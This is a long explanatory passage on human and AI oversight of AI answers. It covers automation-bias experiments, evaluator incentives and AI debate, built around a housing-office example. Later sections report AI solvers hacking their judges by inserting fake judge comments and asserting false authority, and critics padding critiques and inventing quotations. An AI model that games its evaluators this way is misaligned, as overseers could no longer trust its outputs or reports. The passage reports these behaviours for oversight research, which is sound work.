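On the questions the model had got wrong, participants reached the right answer in 72 of 192 cases, or 38 per cent, which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the chat. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by asking in several ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose mistakes are consistent.

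The overall score of 71 per cent implies that participants were right about 82 per cent of the time when the model was right. If disagreeing with the model counts as an objection, the hit rate is 0.38 and the false alarm rate is about 0.18, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. The ordinary reviewer in the housing office's invented test batch had a d′ of 1.28.

Reading both arguments did help on the questions that the model had got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned this analysis and each participant saw only one such question. People who read both arguments also moved less towards the model's answer in general. On average, their odds in its favour roughly tripled, while the other group's grew about fivefold. They may just have been readier to object, but their accuracy showed no matching loss on the questions the model had got right. Their calibration was worse, because their stated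 probabilities were further from the truth overall.

### How research made people surer of wrong answers

In the main experiment, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it and again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the model. On a question where the correct answer was B, one participant wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

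Becoming more confident after an unsuccessful search for errors isn't always a mistake. Suppose an answer has a 75 per cent chance of being right, and a search turns up a contradiction for 30 per cent of wrong answers and, misleadingly, for 10 per cent of right ones. If the search finds no contradiction, the odds become

3 × 0.9/0.7 ≈ 3.9 to 1,

or 79 per cent. If it finds one, they fall to 3 × 0.1/0.3 = 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. So a wrong answer ends up at 79 per cent after seven searches in ten and at 50 per cent after the other three, for an average of about 71. A person who weighs the evidence properly will sometimes become surer of a wrong answer, but their average confidence in wrong answers should fall. The participants' average confidence rose.

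That fits confirmation bias, which is how Recchia and colleagues interpret it. The inference is less certain because all the wrong answers came from the same 12 questions, on which online material may have been unusually misleading, and because participants may have trusted the model too little at first and only gradually adjusted to its known accuracy.

The research guidelines didn't help, and may have made people slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who had them became just as confident in wrong answers as people who didn't, and gained less confidence in right ones. The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, another procedure, also failed to improve verdicts. Experts examined the guidelines for the 12 wrong answers and judged that only 39 per cent were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, rising to 55 per cent among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority.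 Every wrong answer came with at least one useful guideline, but participants couldn't tell which ones were useful.

The ten people who worked without AI averaged about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 88 and 90 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50 and 58 per cent. The model's answers seem to have raised the scores of weak researchers and lowered those of strong ones. This is only a hint, because the group was small and not randomly assigned, but it gives offices a reason to worry about showing their best caseworkers the system's answer first.

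Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple procedures, two-option questions and non-expert evaluators. Experts might show much less bias. Both models also date from 2023. A model from late 2026 would probably write better guidelines, but its remaining mistakes would be harder to find, and people would have more reason to defer to it.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

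An influential earlier experiment was more encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts to find out why.

On factual exam questions, people did better when they talked to the model less. They sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and did best when they sent none. In a repeat experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This suggests people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

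Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time, and a person knows 30 per cent of the answers, spread evenly over the model's right and wrong ones. Together they score

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79,

which is nine points better than the model alone. With a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, they score 0.965, a gain of only 1.5 points.

The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy, because difficult questions lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers whatever people do. The strategy also can't explain the other half of Bowman's results. People with the model did better than the model alone on questions about long stories that they had no time to read in full, and they can't have known many of those answers in advance. Conversation length made no difference on those questions.

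### Hundreds of experiments on people with AI

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI, mostly older kinds. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Compared with the better of the two, the combination did worse on tasks that involved making a decision and better on tasks that involved creating something. It also did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI.

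Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. They covered 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis, and got very similar results. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). If scores are normally distributed, a g of −0.35 puts the average combined score at about the 36th percentile of the better partner's scores. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone, so this second result is less certain than the first.

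These results suggest that someone who only wants right answers should let the better partner work alone. The implication for oversight is less clear, because most of these experiments scored overall performance, and an overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still catch the few faults that matter most. The averages also combine very different results. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues say this association still needs to be tested in controlled experiments. A reanalysis of the 2024 data, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), found better results where people got both explanations from the AI and feedback on whether they had been right. Without that feedback, an evaluator has little chance to learn when the model fails.

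Some results are clear exceptions to the average. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5 per cent of questions correctly alone, and working with GPT-4o raised their score by about 24 percentage points, above GPT-4o's own score. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o couldn't solve alone, which copying its answers can't explain. But they were solving problems together with the model, and an evaluator who receives a finished answer has less opportunity to do that.

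### Writing down an answer first

Having evaluators write down their own answer first is meant to reduce anchoring, and experiments confirm that the order matters. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested numerical estimates by showing people an anchor either before or after the relevant information. Those who saw the anchor first moved 51 per cent of the way from it to the true value, compared with 68 per cent for those who saw it afterwards. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews swayed people's opinions more when they came before the reviews than when they came after. The user reviews themselves had the same influence in either position.

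Reducing a model's influence on the person evaluating its answer helps only when the model is wrong. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after making their own diagnosis. The doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent on their own and 82 per cent after consulting the AI. The difference between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by about 9 percentage points. The AI alone did at least as well as either group, so doctors had more to gain by following it than by resisting it. The trial therefore doesn't show which order helps doctors catch more of an AI's mistakes.

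The doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. GPT-4 had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but its answers appeared to lean towards the doctor's. The housing office can avoid this by having the system finish its calculation before anyone enters the caseworker's figure.

Older research tested the effect on people's mistakes more directly. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), withholding the AI's recommendation or making people commit to an answer before seeing it reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three methods meant to keep people from automatically accepting the recommendation failed in an experiment where 373 people assessed how likely psychiatric patients were to be violent.

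Writing an answer first is not enough on its own to prevent the bias. Everyone in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments recorded their own probabilities before seeing the model's answer, and the bias appeared anyway. No group skipped this step for comparison, so it may still have reduced the bias. But people have little reason to stick with a first guess that is right 55 per cent of the time.

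People with a firmer opinion can have the opposite problem, rejecting most advice that contradicts them whether or not it is good. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI contradicted a person's judgment, people kept their answer 80 per cent of the time if the AI was wrong, but changed it only 34 per cent of the time if the AI was right.

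Berger and colleagues propose that the person and the AI each decide alone and that, if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. In simulations with existing data, this method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice. It needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

The procedure improved results only where the AI was right, by 10.4 points, and worsened them by 11.9 points where the AI was wrong. The AI was right in 77 per cent of cases, so out of 100 decisions the procedure prevents about 8 errors in which people would have rejected a right answer, and adds nearly 3 in which they accept a wrong one. The usual procedure is better if accepting a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That might well be the case in an office that employs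 people mainly to catch the system's errors.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project in which people labelled texts in several languages, used a gentler version. Annotators recorded their own labels before the project revealed the model's, and an expert then reviewed the disagreements. People had missed some things that the model labelled correctly, such as an Italian remark that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian", which they should have labelled as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. The model's labels were therefore still useful even though people answered first. However, the expert saw the model's labels, and the project didn't compare this order with any other.

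### Hiding the verdict, or the name of the developer

An office can also leave out the AI's opinion, rather than delay it, and show people only the evidence behind it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. A separate AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The raters always saw the sentence, but how much of the fact-checker's work they saw varied.

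The fact-checker judged about 88 per cent of the sentences correctly, and single raters about 75 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the fact-checker was right only about 60 per cent of the time, and people did better. Sending only those sentences to people and combining several ratings for each raised overall accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent.

On those difficult sentences, seeing the evidence (search results and quotations) without the verdict raised raters' accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. No other form of help raised it significantly. When the fact-checker was right, raters who saw everything except the confidence score were right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who saw only the evidence. But when the fact-checker was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were significantly less accurate than those who had no help.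 Raters who saw only the evidence were right 64.0 per cent of the time in those cases, compared with 61.5 per cent without help.

People became better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, since they agreed more with the right ones without agreeing more with the wrong ones. Overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent when raters were given evidence and each sentence received several ratings. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that, with the fuller display, raters "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer.

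In a later round, many raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75 to 83 per cent. The evidence no longer helped them, and the full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that the right form of help changes as raters improve, so an office would have to repeat the test from time to time.

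To hide the verdict, the housing office would give the caseworker the payslips, the employer's letter and the rule on back pay, but not the figure of 29,000 or the word "ineligible". This works for a decision with a few possible outcomes. But an evaluator has to see an essay or a computer program to judge it, so in those cases the office can hide only another model's assessment of it.

An evaluator may also favour an answer because of who made the model. Hiding the developer's name is easy, but the available experiments tested this only on AI judges, not people, and their results differ. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), names had a large effect, with Gemini's preference for texts labelled as the work of Anthropic's Claude rising from 11 to 51 per cent. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight newer models ranked answers to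 medical questions. They favoured their own, and revealing the names reduced this preference by only about 8 per cent. Most of the bias probably came from features such as style and formatting, which remain visible when the name is hidden. People who use one chatbot every day may also recognise its style, but that is a guess.

### Correcting a value that is already filled in

Evaluators often receive a form with the AI's answer already filled in. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this by having 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", and participants judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

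Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right one. This small extra task made people object less, so they missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms. Overall accuracy was 68 per cent with the extra task and 66 per cent without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. The requirement therefore mainly raised the threshold for objecting. A caseworker who has to recalculate the cleaner's income before rejecting the system's figure has the same incentive not to object. If missed errors are the greater harm, the office should let one person flag a figure and another correct it.

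How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82 per cent of mistyped figures and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31 per cent of those that broke a rule about which emissions count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. The system's mistake about the cleaner's back pay is of this last type.

People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they raised more false alarms. The study measured existing attitudes, so it can't show that making someone more sceptical would make them more accurate. Seeing three wrong figures at the start didn't make participants more careful with the rest.

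Beck and colleagues had no group that filled in the figures from scratch, so they can't say whether the suggestions did more good than harm. They cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot, which found that errors were more systematic when people corrected suggested labels and more random when they labeled without suggestions. Agreement between annotators who correct suggestions is therefore a poor sign of accuracy. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a model's suggestions also anchored crowdworkers' labels in a deliberately ambiguous task. Such a shift is particularly hard to notice when there is no clear right answer to check against.

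### Paying people to be right

Paying evaluators for accuracy has had little effect so far, though it should help if they defer because checking is hard work. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of their participants, which made no difference. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, the last 39 participants could earn $15 for each correct answer, but they too became surer of wrong answers after doing their research.

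Larger effects appeared when mistakes also cost money. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was almost always wrong, so following it couldn't count as sensible delegation. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

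| | No AI | No AI, with payment | AI advice | AI advice, with payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Declined to answer | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Average confidence (out of 100) | 30 | 38 | 76 | 74 |

Payment made people ask for advice slightly less often (4.9 times in six questions instead of 5.4) and answer more questions correctly. Their confidence when AI was present barely changed. In a later experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and payment again raised the share of correct answers, from 7 to 14 per cent. These low scores suggest that an evaluator needs more than a financial motive to admit not knowing, but they are a poor guide to ordinary use because the advice was deliberately wrong.

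All of these schemes rewarded right answers, and none paid people specifically for finding faults. Such a payment would change the threshold in a predictable way. If a caseworker earns R for each fault found and loses F for each false alarm, flagging an answer pays on average whenever the chance p that it is faulty satisfies

p × R > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (R + F).

With a reward of 4 pounds and a penalty of 1 pound, the caseworker should flag any answer with more than a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. Without a penalty, the caseworker earns the most by flagging everything. Payment makes people better at telling wrong answers from right ones only if it leads them to check more carefully and careful checking can reveal the fault. A larger reward won't help a caseworker who doesn't know the rule on back pay find the cleaner's 6,000 pounds.

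## Judging a debate between two AI systems

In a debate, one AI system gives an answer, a second argues against it, and a judge decides which system to believe. The judge therefore has help finding the answer's faults, which an evaluator reading a single answer does not. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

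### A debate, turn by turn

Suppose a caseworker who hasn't read the cleaner's file judges a debate about her claim for rent support. In the first round, one system argues that the cleaner is ineligible because her payslips add up to 29,000. The other argues that she is eligible because 6,000 of that was back pay.

In the second round, the first system replies that the money reached her account this year and therefore counts. The second quotes the employer's letter and the city's rule that excludes such payments. In the third round, the first system claims that the rule applies only to back pay ordered by a court, and the second quotes the whole rule, which has no such condition. The caseworker then picks a winner. In some versions of debate, the judge can ask questions between rounds.

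Debate is supposed to favor the truth because lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A system that defends a false claim has to explain away every document that contradicts it, while its opponent needs to find only one that can't be explained away. Each explanation the first system invents also gives its opponent something else to disprove. If developers train both systems to win, the systems should therefore learn that honest arguments win more often.

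This works only if the judge can recognise a refutation. The caseworker doesn't need to know the rule on back pay beforehand, but has to see that it settles the dispute. They also have to tell a real flaw from an invented one and ignore a confident tone. A judge who can't do this has no good basis for choosing between two systems that accuse each other of mistakes. Irving and his co-authors acknowledged that they didn't know whether people would understand the debates well enough.

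Debate removes one source of error. A judge who has to choose between two answers can't err by being too ready or too reluctant to object, because rejecting one answer means accepting the other. But the judge may still favour the system that argues first or at greater length.

### What debate has to beat

In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy, in which one person argued for an assigned answer. A year later, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. With the most persuasive models, human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after a consultancy and 60 per cent without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, which was encouraging because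 it could just as easily have helped the side defending the wrong answer.

In both experiments, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the judge learning what was in the text through the quotations. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the text too.

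Beating assigned consultancy is weak evidence for debate, because half of the consultants argued for a wrong answer, while every debate included someone arguing for the right one. Comparing debate with open consultancy shows whether the opponent adds anything, and comparing it with direct answering, where the judge works without help, shows whether debate is worth using at all.

Debate has a weaker record in these harder comparisons. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested it with AI models as judges. Debate beat direct answering when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. When the AI systems could choose which answer to defend, judges were convinced of the wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy.

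### Judges who already have an opinion

People who judge a debate about an unfamiliar story have no opinion to defend. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested judges who did have opinions in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views.

The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Each judge first said whether they thought the claim was true and how sure they were. They then questioned either two debaters or a single consultant over three rounds and gave a final verdict. GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants and could cite sources. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

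| Correct verdicts | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Judges with mainstream views and sceptical judges both became about 7 points more accurate after a debate. Debate's lead over consultancy was much larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and made sceptics more accurate. The lead of 4.7 points among sceptics could be due to chance (p = 0.2), and so could the difference between the two groups' leads (p = 0.13). This experiment is therefore poor evidence that debate suits people with mainstream views better.

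The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change to those about COVID-19, and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The 10-point lead was on the COVID-19 claims, so the lead on climate claims was presumably smaller.

The judges' 7-point improvement over their own first answers is more informative than debate's lead over consultancy, because it doesn't depend on how often a consultant argued for something false. But no group read the same sources without a debate, so some of the improvement may have come from the sources.

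The COVID-19 results also allow a rough estimate of how open consultancy would have done. Judges ended up with the right answer in about 84 per cent of the sessions where the consultant argued for it, and in about 37 per cent of those where the consultant argued against it. If a consultant chose its own answers and was right with probability p, judges who reacted in the same way would be right with probability

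0.84p + 0.37(1 − p).

By this estimate, judges advised by an open consultant would match debate's 70.1 per cent if the consultant were right about 70 per cent of the time, and would beat it if the consultant were right more often. The estimate is crude because judges may follow a consultant more readily if they know it is giving its own answer.

Debate also improved calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always claims to be 50 per cent sure scores 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after debates, and worse after consultancies.

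Judges with mainstream views were talked out of a correct initial answer in 22.9 per cent of their consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6 per cent of their debates. An opponent seems to protect people from a persuasive but wrong adviser, at least when both systems argue mainly from evidence, as they did here.

### Persuasive devices on the right side and the wrong side

Debaters can use rhetoric as well as evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric could sway human judges while the facts of the case stayed the same. The study used four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI system accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had often believed guilty.

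Each debate had six turns. Both systems first described the case, each choosing facts that suited its side. Both then made their accusations, and finally each replied to the other. They could interpret the evidence as they liked but were told not to invent any.

The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and reply to include one of four persuasive devices:

- *Anchoring* repositioned information that the side had already introduced, so that it would shape how the judge read the rest.
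- *Verbosity* made the argument longer and added another supporting reason.
- *Fallacies* put faulty reasoning into the argument, such as a false choice between two options or a distorted version of the opponent's case.
- *Jargon* replaced plain words with technical or legal language.

Each story had one plain debate and 16 rewritten ones, with each device appearing in two versions on the true side and two on the false side, for a total of 68 debates. The analysis covered 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they named the culprit.

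On average, the devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The shift is measured from a debate without a device, so the gap between using a device and facing one is about twice as large. If the true side would win 55 per cent of debates without a device, it would win roughly 64 per cent when it used one and 46 per cent when its opponent did.

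The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant alone, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that the devices worked as a group, but not which ones did. The verbosity result is also hard to interpret, because the longer argument contained an additional reason, and being persuaded by a reason isn't necessarily bias.

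The rhetorical devices had also been screened for persuasiveness. Six AI models judged every debate before any person saw it, and the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if the device swayed at least one model towards its side and none away from it. They regenerated the rest. The devices that passed probably had more effect on people than randomly chosen rhetoric would have, but a system that had learned from thousands of verdicts what persuades people may have a larger effect still.

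A bigger limitation is that the opponent could not respond to the rhetorical device. The researchers rewrote one side's turns but left the other side's unchanged, so if the rewrite added a false choice to one system's accusation, the opponent's reply still answered the original version. A debate opponent is supposed to expose such flaws. The experiment is good evidence that judges don't discount rhetoric on their own, but it probably overstates how well rhetoric would work against an opponent who could point it out.

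After giving their verdict, only 30 per cent of judges correctly identified the side that had used a manipulative rhetorical device, and 11 per cent identified the device. Of those who identified the side, 48 per cent had voted for it, compared with 63 per cent of the others. Recognising the rhetoric may have protected them. But judges were asked after the verdict, so some may also have called an argument biased because they had already rejected it.

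### Whoever speaks first

Speaking order may have swayed the judges too. Judges named the culprit 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second.

The second figure means that the side accusing the innocent suspect won 59 per cent of the time when it spoke first. Judges thus chose the first speaker almost as often when it was wrong (59 per cent) as when it was right (63 per cent). Treating a vote for the first speaker like a flag raised by a reviewer gives

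d′ = z(0.63) − z(0.59) ≈ 0.33 − 0.23 = 0.10,

which is close to no discrimination at all. On these figures, the judges were mostly picking the first speaker.

But the true side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two. If the culprits in the first two stories were easier to identify, the same gap would appear even if speaking order had no effect. With only four stories, that is quite possible. Researchers would have to run the same debates in both orders to find out.

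Liu and colleagues also found that people voted for the side with the device 67 per cent of the time when it spoke first and 50 per cent when it spoke second. Each device appeared on both sides in every story, so this gap can't arise alone from some culprits being easier to identify than others. It could still arise if the first speaker had a more convincing case.

The experiment shows that people can still do little better than chance on a difficult question after a complete, factually accurate debate. We can't conclude from it that debate is worse than other methods, because nobody judged the stories without a debate or with a single adviser.

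### Arranging the judge's task

The housing office can draw some practical conclusions for its caseworkers, although these are mostly inferences and not tested remedies.

An agency whose caseworkers judge these debates should balance the speaking order. Letting each side open half of the debates would stop one side from benefiting overall, but individual claimants would still win or lose because of who spoke first. For important claims, two caseworkers could read the same debate in opposite orders, and a third could review the file if they disagreed. The order can be reversed only if the systems write each round without seeing what the other is writing, as they did in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, because otherwise one text replies to the other. None of these experiments tested whether reversing the order makes human verdicts more accurate.

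The office could also make caseworkers tie each verdict to evidence. In the cleaner's case, they would name the document that settles the dispute and open it to check the quotation. Among Liu's judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. This correlation may not be causal, because better judges may notice physical evidence more, or the evidence may have been more conclusive in the easier stories. Google DeepMind's fact-checking raters benefited from seeing evidence without a verdict, but they weren't judging debates. The poor record of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses is a reason to test the requirement before relying on it.

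Finally, the caseworker shouldn't know which answer the system prefers. A caseworker who knows that the system calculated 29,000 before the debate may defer to that figure, whatever the opponent says. Assigning the sides at random hides the preference that open formats reveal. Research by Carro and colleagues suggests that models argue more effectively for what they already believe, so some of the preference may still show. None of these experiments compared human debate judges who knew the system's preference with judges who didn't.

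If the system is right 95 per cent of the time, its preference is better evidence than most debates, and a judge who can't see it will make more mistakes overall. But hiding the preference gives the office an independent verdict to compare with the system's own answer afterwards. The office can then look again at the claims on which the two disagree.

### Weaker models as judges

Many researchers replace the human judge with an AI model weaker than the debaters. The weaker model is a rough stand-in for a person supervising a more capable system, and using it lets researchers run far more debates.

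*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports one of the fairer tests, because it uses open consultancy as the baseline. One system proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic then chose whether to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate improved the judge's verdicts for three of five combinations of debater and judge, and made no difference for the other two.

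In the three successful combinations, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. The critic therefore helped judges tell right solutions from wrong ones, rather than just making them more likely to reject any solution.

In the two unsuccessful combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solutions much less once there was a critic, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony to summarise. A caseworker could make the same mistake by noting that "the second system disagrees" without opening the employer's letter. With only five combinations, we can't tell whether the weak critics or the lack of checking mattered more. Still, the finding suggests a simple test the office could run on old claims to see whether the critic is better than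 the caseworkers at spotting wrong refusals.

A single critique brought most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. If that also applies to people, the office could skip the later rounds and spend the time checking the critique.

Two of the same researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, also reported much less favourable results, with debate doing worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on coding and reasoning tasks. Showing the judge the debaters' answers without their arguments worked at least as well as either procedure. The main problem arose when both debaters were wrong, because judges then tended to accept whichever argument sounded plausible. The case for debate assumes that one side is defending the truth. For example, if one system calculates the cleaner's income as 29,000 and the other as 27,000, both above the limit, neither will mention the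 back pay.

AI judges can also outperform people. In Rahman's experiment, GPT-4o judged COVID-19 debates about as accurately as people did, at 69.8 per cent. When it role-played a particular participant, using that person's background and beliefs, and the debaters knew this background, its accuracy was 78.5 per cent. Such a judge may be more accurate than the person it imitates, but it can't replace that person as an independent check if it runs on the same model as the debaters.

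### What happens when systems train on the verdicts

The debaters discussed so far have not learned from the judge. If developers reward a system for winning, it will gradually adopt whatever wins, including arguments that exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called judge hacking. The devices in Liu's experiment raised the chance of winning on both the true and false sides, so training on such verdicts would encourage debaters to use them on either side. However, Liu and colleagues told their models which devices to use and did not test whether models would discover them.

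An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how quickly a model can learn to exploit an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model judged whether each solution was right, and training rewarded only the judge's approval. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to monitor the experiment.

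When the solver trained without an opponent, the judge approved more and more of its solutions, while the share that were correct first rose and then fell. The solver had learned to add comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30 per cent complete. It also used an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

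The researchers then trained a critic alongside the solver, with a reward that rose as the judge's approval of the solution fell. The judge stayed much more reliable, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, up from 72.6 per cent without the critic. A solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent. The gain at the peak was small, but accuracy also stayed near the peak instead of falling, which matters more in practice because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

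The critic could also hack the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, apparently because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

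Instructions had little effect on the critic's behaviour. In one version, the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because its reward was higher when the judge rejected a solution. An office that asks a human critic to be fair but pays only for successful objections would create the same incentive.

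With a weaker judge, which could neither reason privately nor write more than 50 words, the critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply largely made up for the judge's weakness, but it brought no advantage with the stronger judge. A reply is most useful when the critic has learned to bluff and the judge can't check its claims. This may explain why later rounds added nothing in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where the critics had not trained against their judges.

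*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that models trained on mathematics problems could easily exploit AI judges with ordinary wrong solutions. A reviewer who looks only for odd tricks or fake comments would miss these answers.

None of these training experiments used human judges. People probably wouldn't accept a comment written to look like their own verdict, but they have other weaknesses, perhaps including a preference for the first speaker. A computer can check answers in mathematics, and it is much less clear whether a critic keeps a judge reliable in disputes about fairness or values.

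### Letting the two systems agree

In a debate, neither side can admit that its opponent is right. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, removed this restriction. Two AI systems that had reached different answers looked for the *crux*, the specific premise or step on which they disagreed. After each exchange, either system could keep its answer or adopt the other's. If they agreed, the judge checked their shared answer. Otherwise, the judge had a narrower question to decide.

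In the cleaner's case, the debate might soon show that the systems agree about every payslip and disagree only about whether back pay counts. The caseworker could then look up one rule instead of following an argument about the cleaner's whole income.

On difficult questions from science and other specialist fields, weaker AI judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with this method and 49.2 per cent after a debate. One of the two systems started with the right answer in each dispute, so the judges in the debates did about as well as picking at random.

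Jiang and colleagues explain the advantage by splitting the outcomes into three groups: both systems settle on the right answer, both settle on the wrong one, or they remain divided. If the judge accepts every agreement, then

accuracy = chance of agreeing on the right answer + chance of remaining divided × judge's accuracy on divided cases.

Suppose the systems agree on the right answer in 50 of 100 disputes, agree on the wrong one in 20, and leave the other 30 to the judge. A judge who is right in 55 per cent of disputes would end up with 50 + 0.55 × 30 = 66.5 right answers, compared with 55 if the systems debated all 100. A judge who is right in 80 per cent would end up with 74, compared with 80. In this example, letting the systems agree helps any judge whose accuracy is below 50/70, or about 71 per cent, and harms a more accurate one. The method therefore suits a caseworker with no training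 in tax law more than an experienced one who can follow the dispute.

The 20 agreements on a wrong answer are the main danger for oversight. When two capable systems agree, the judge no longer hears the case for the right answer, which a debate would have included, and has little reason to look further. The office could reduce this danger by showing the caseworker the original disagreement and the argument that ended it, although Jiang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't test how well people would catch a false agreement.

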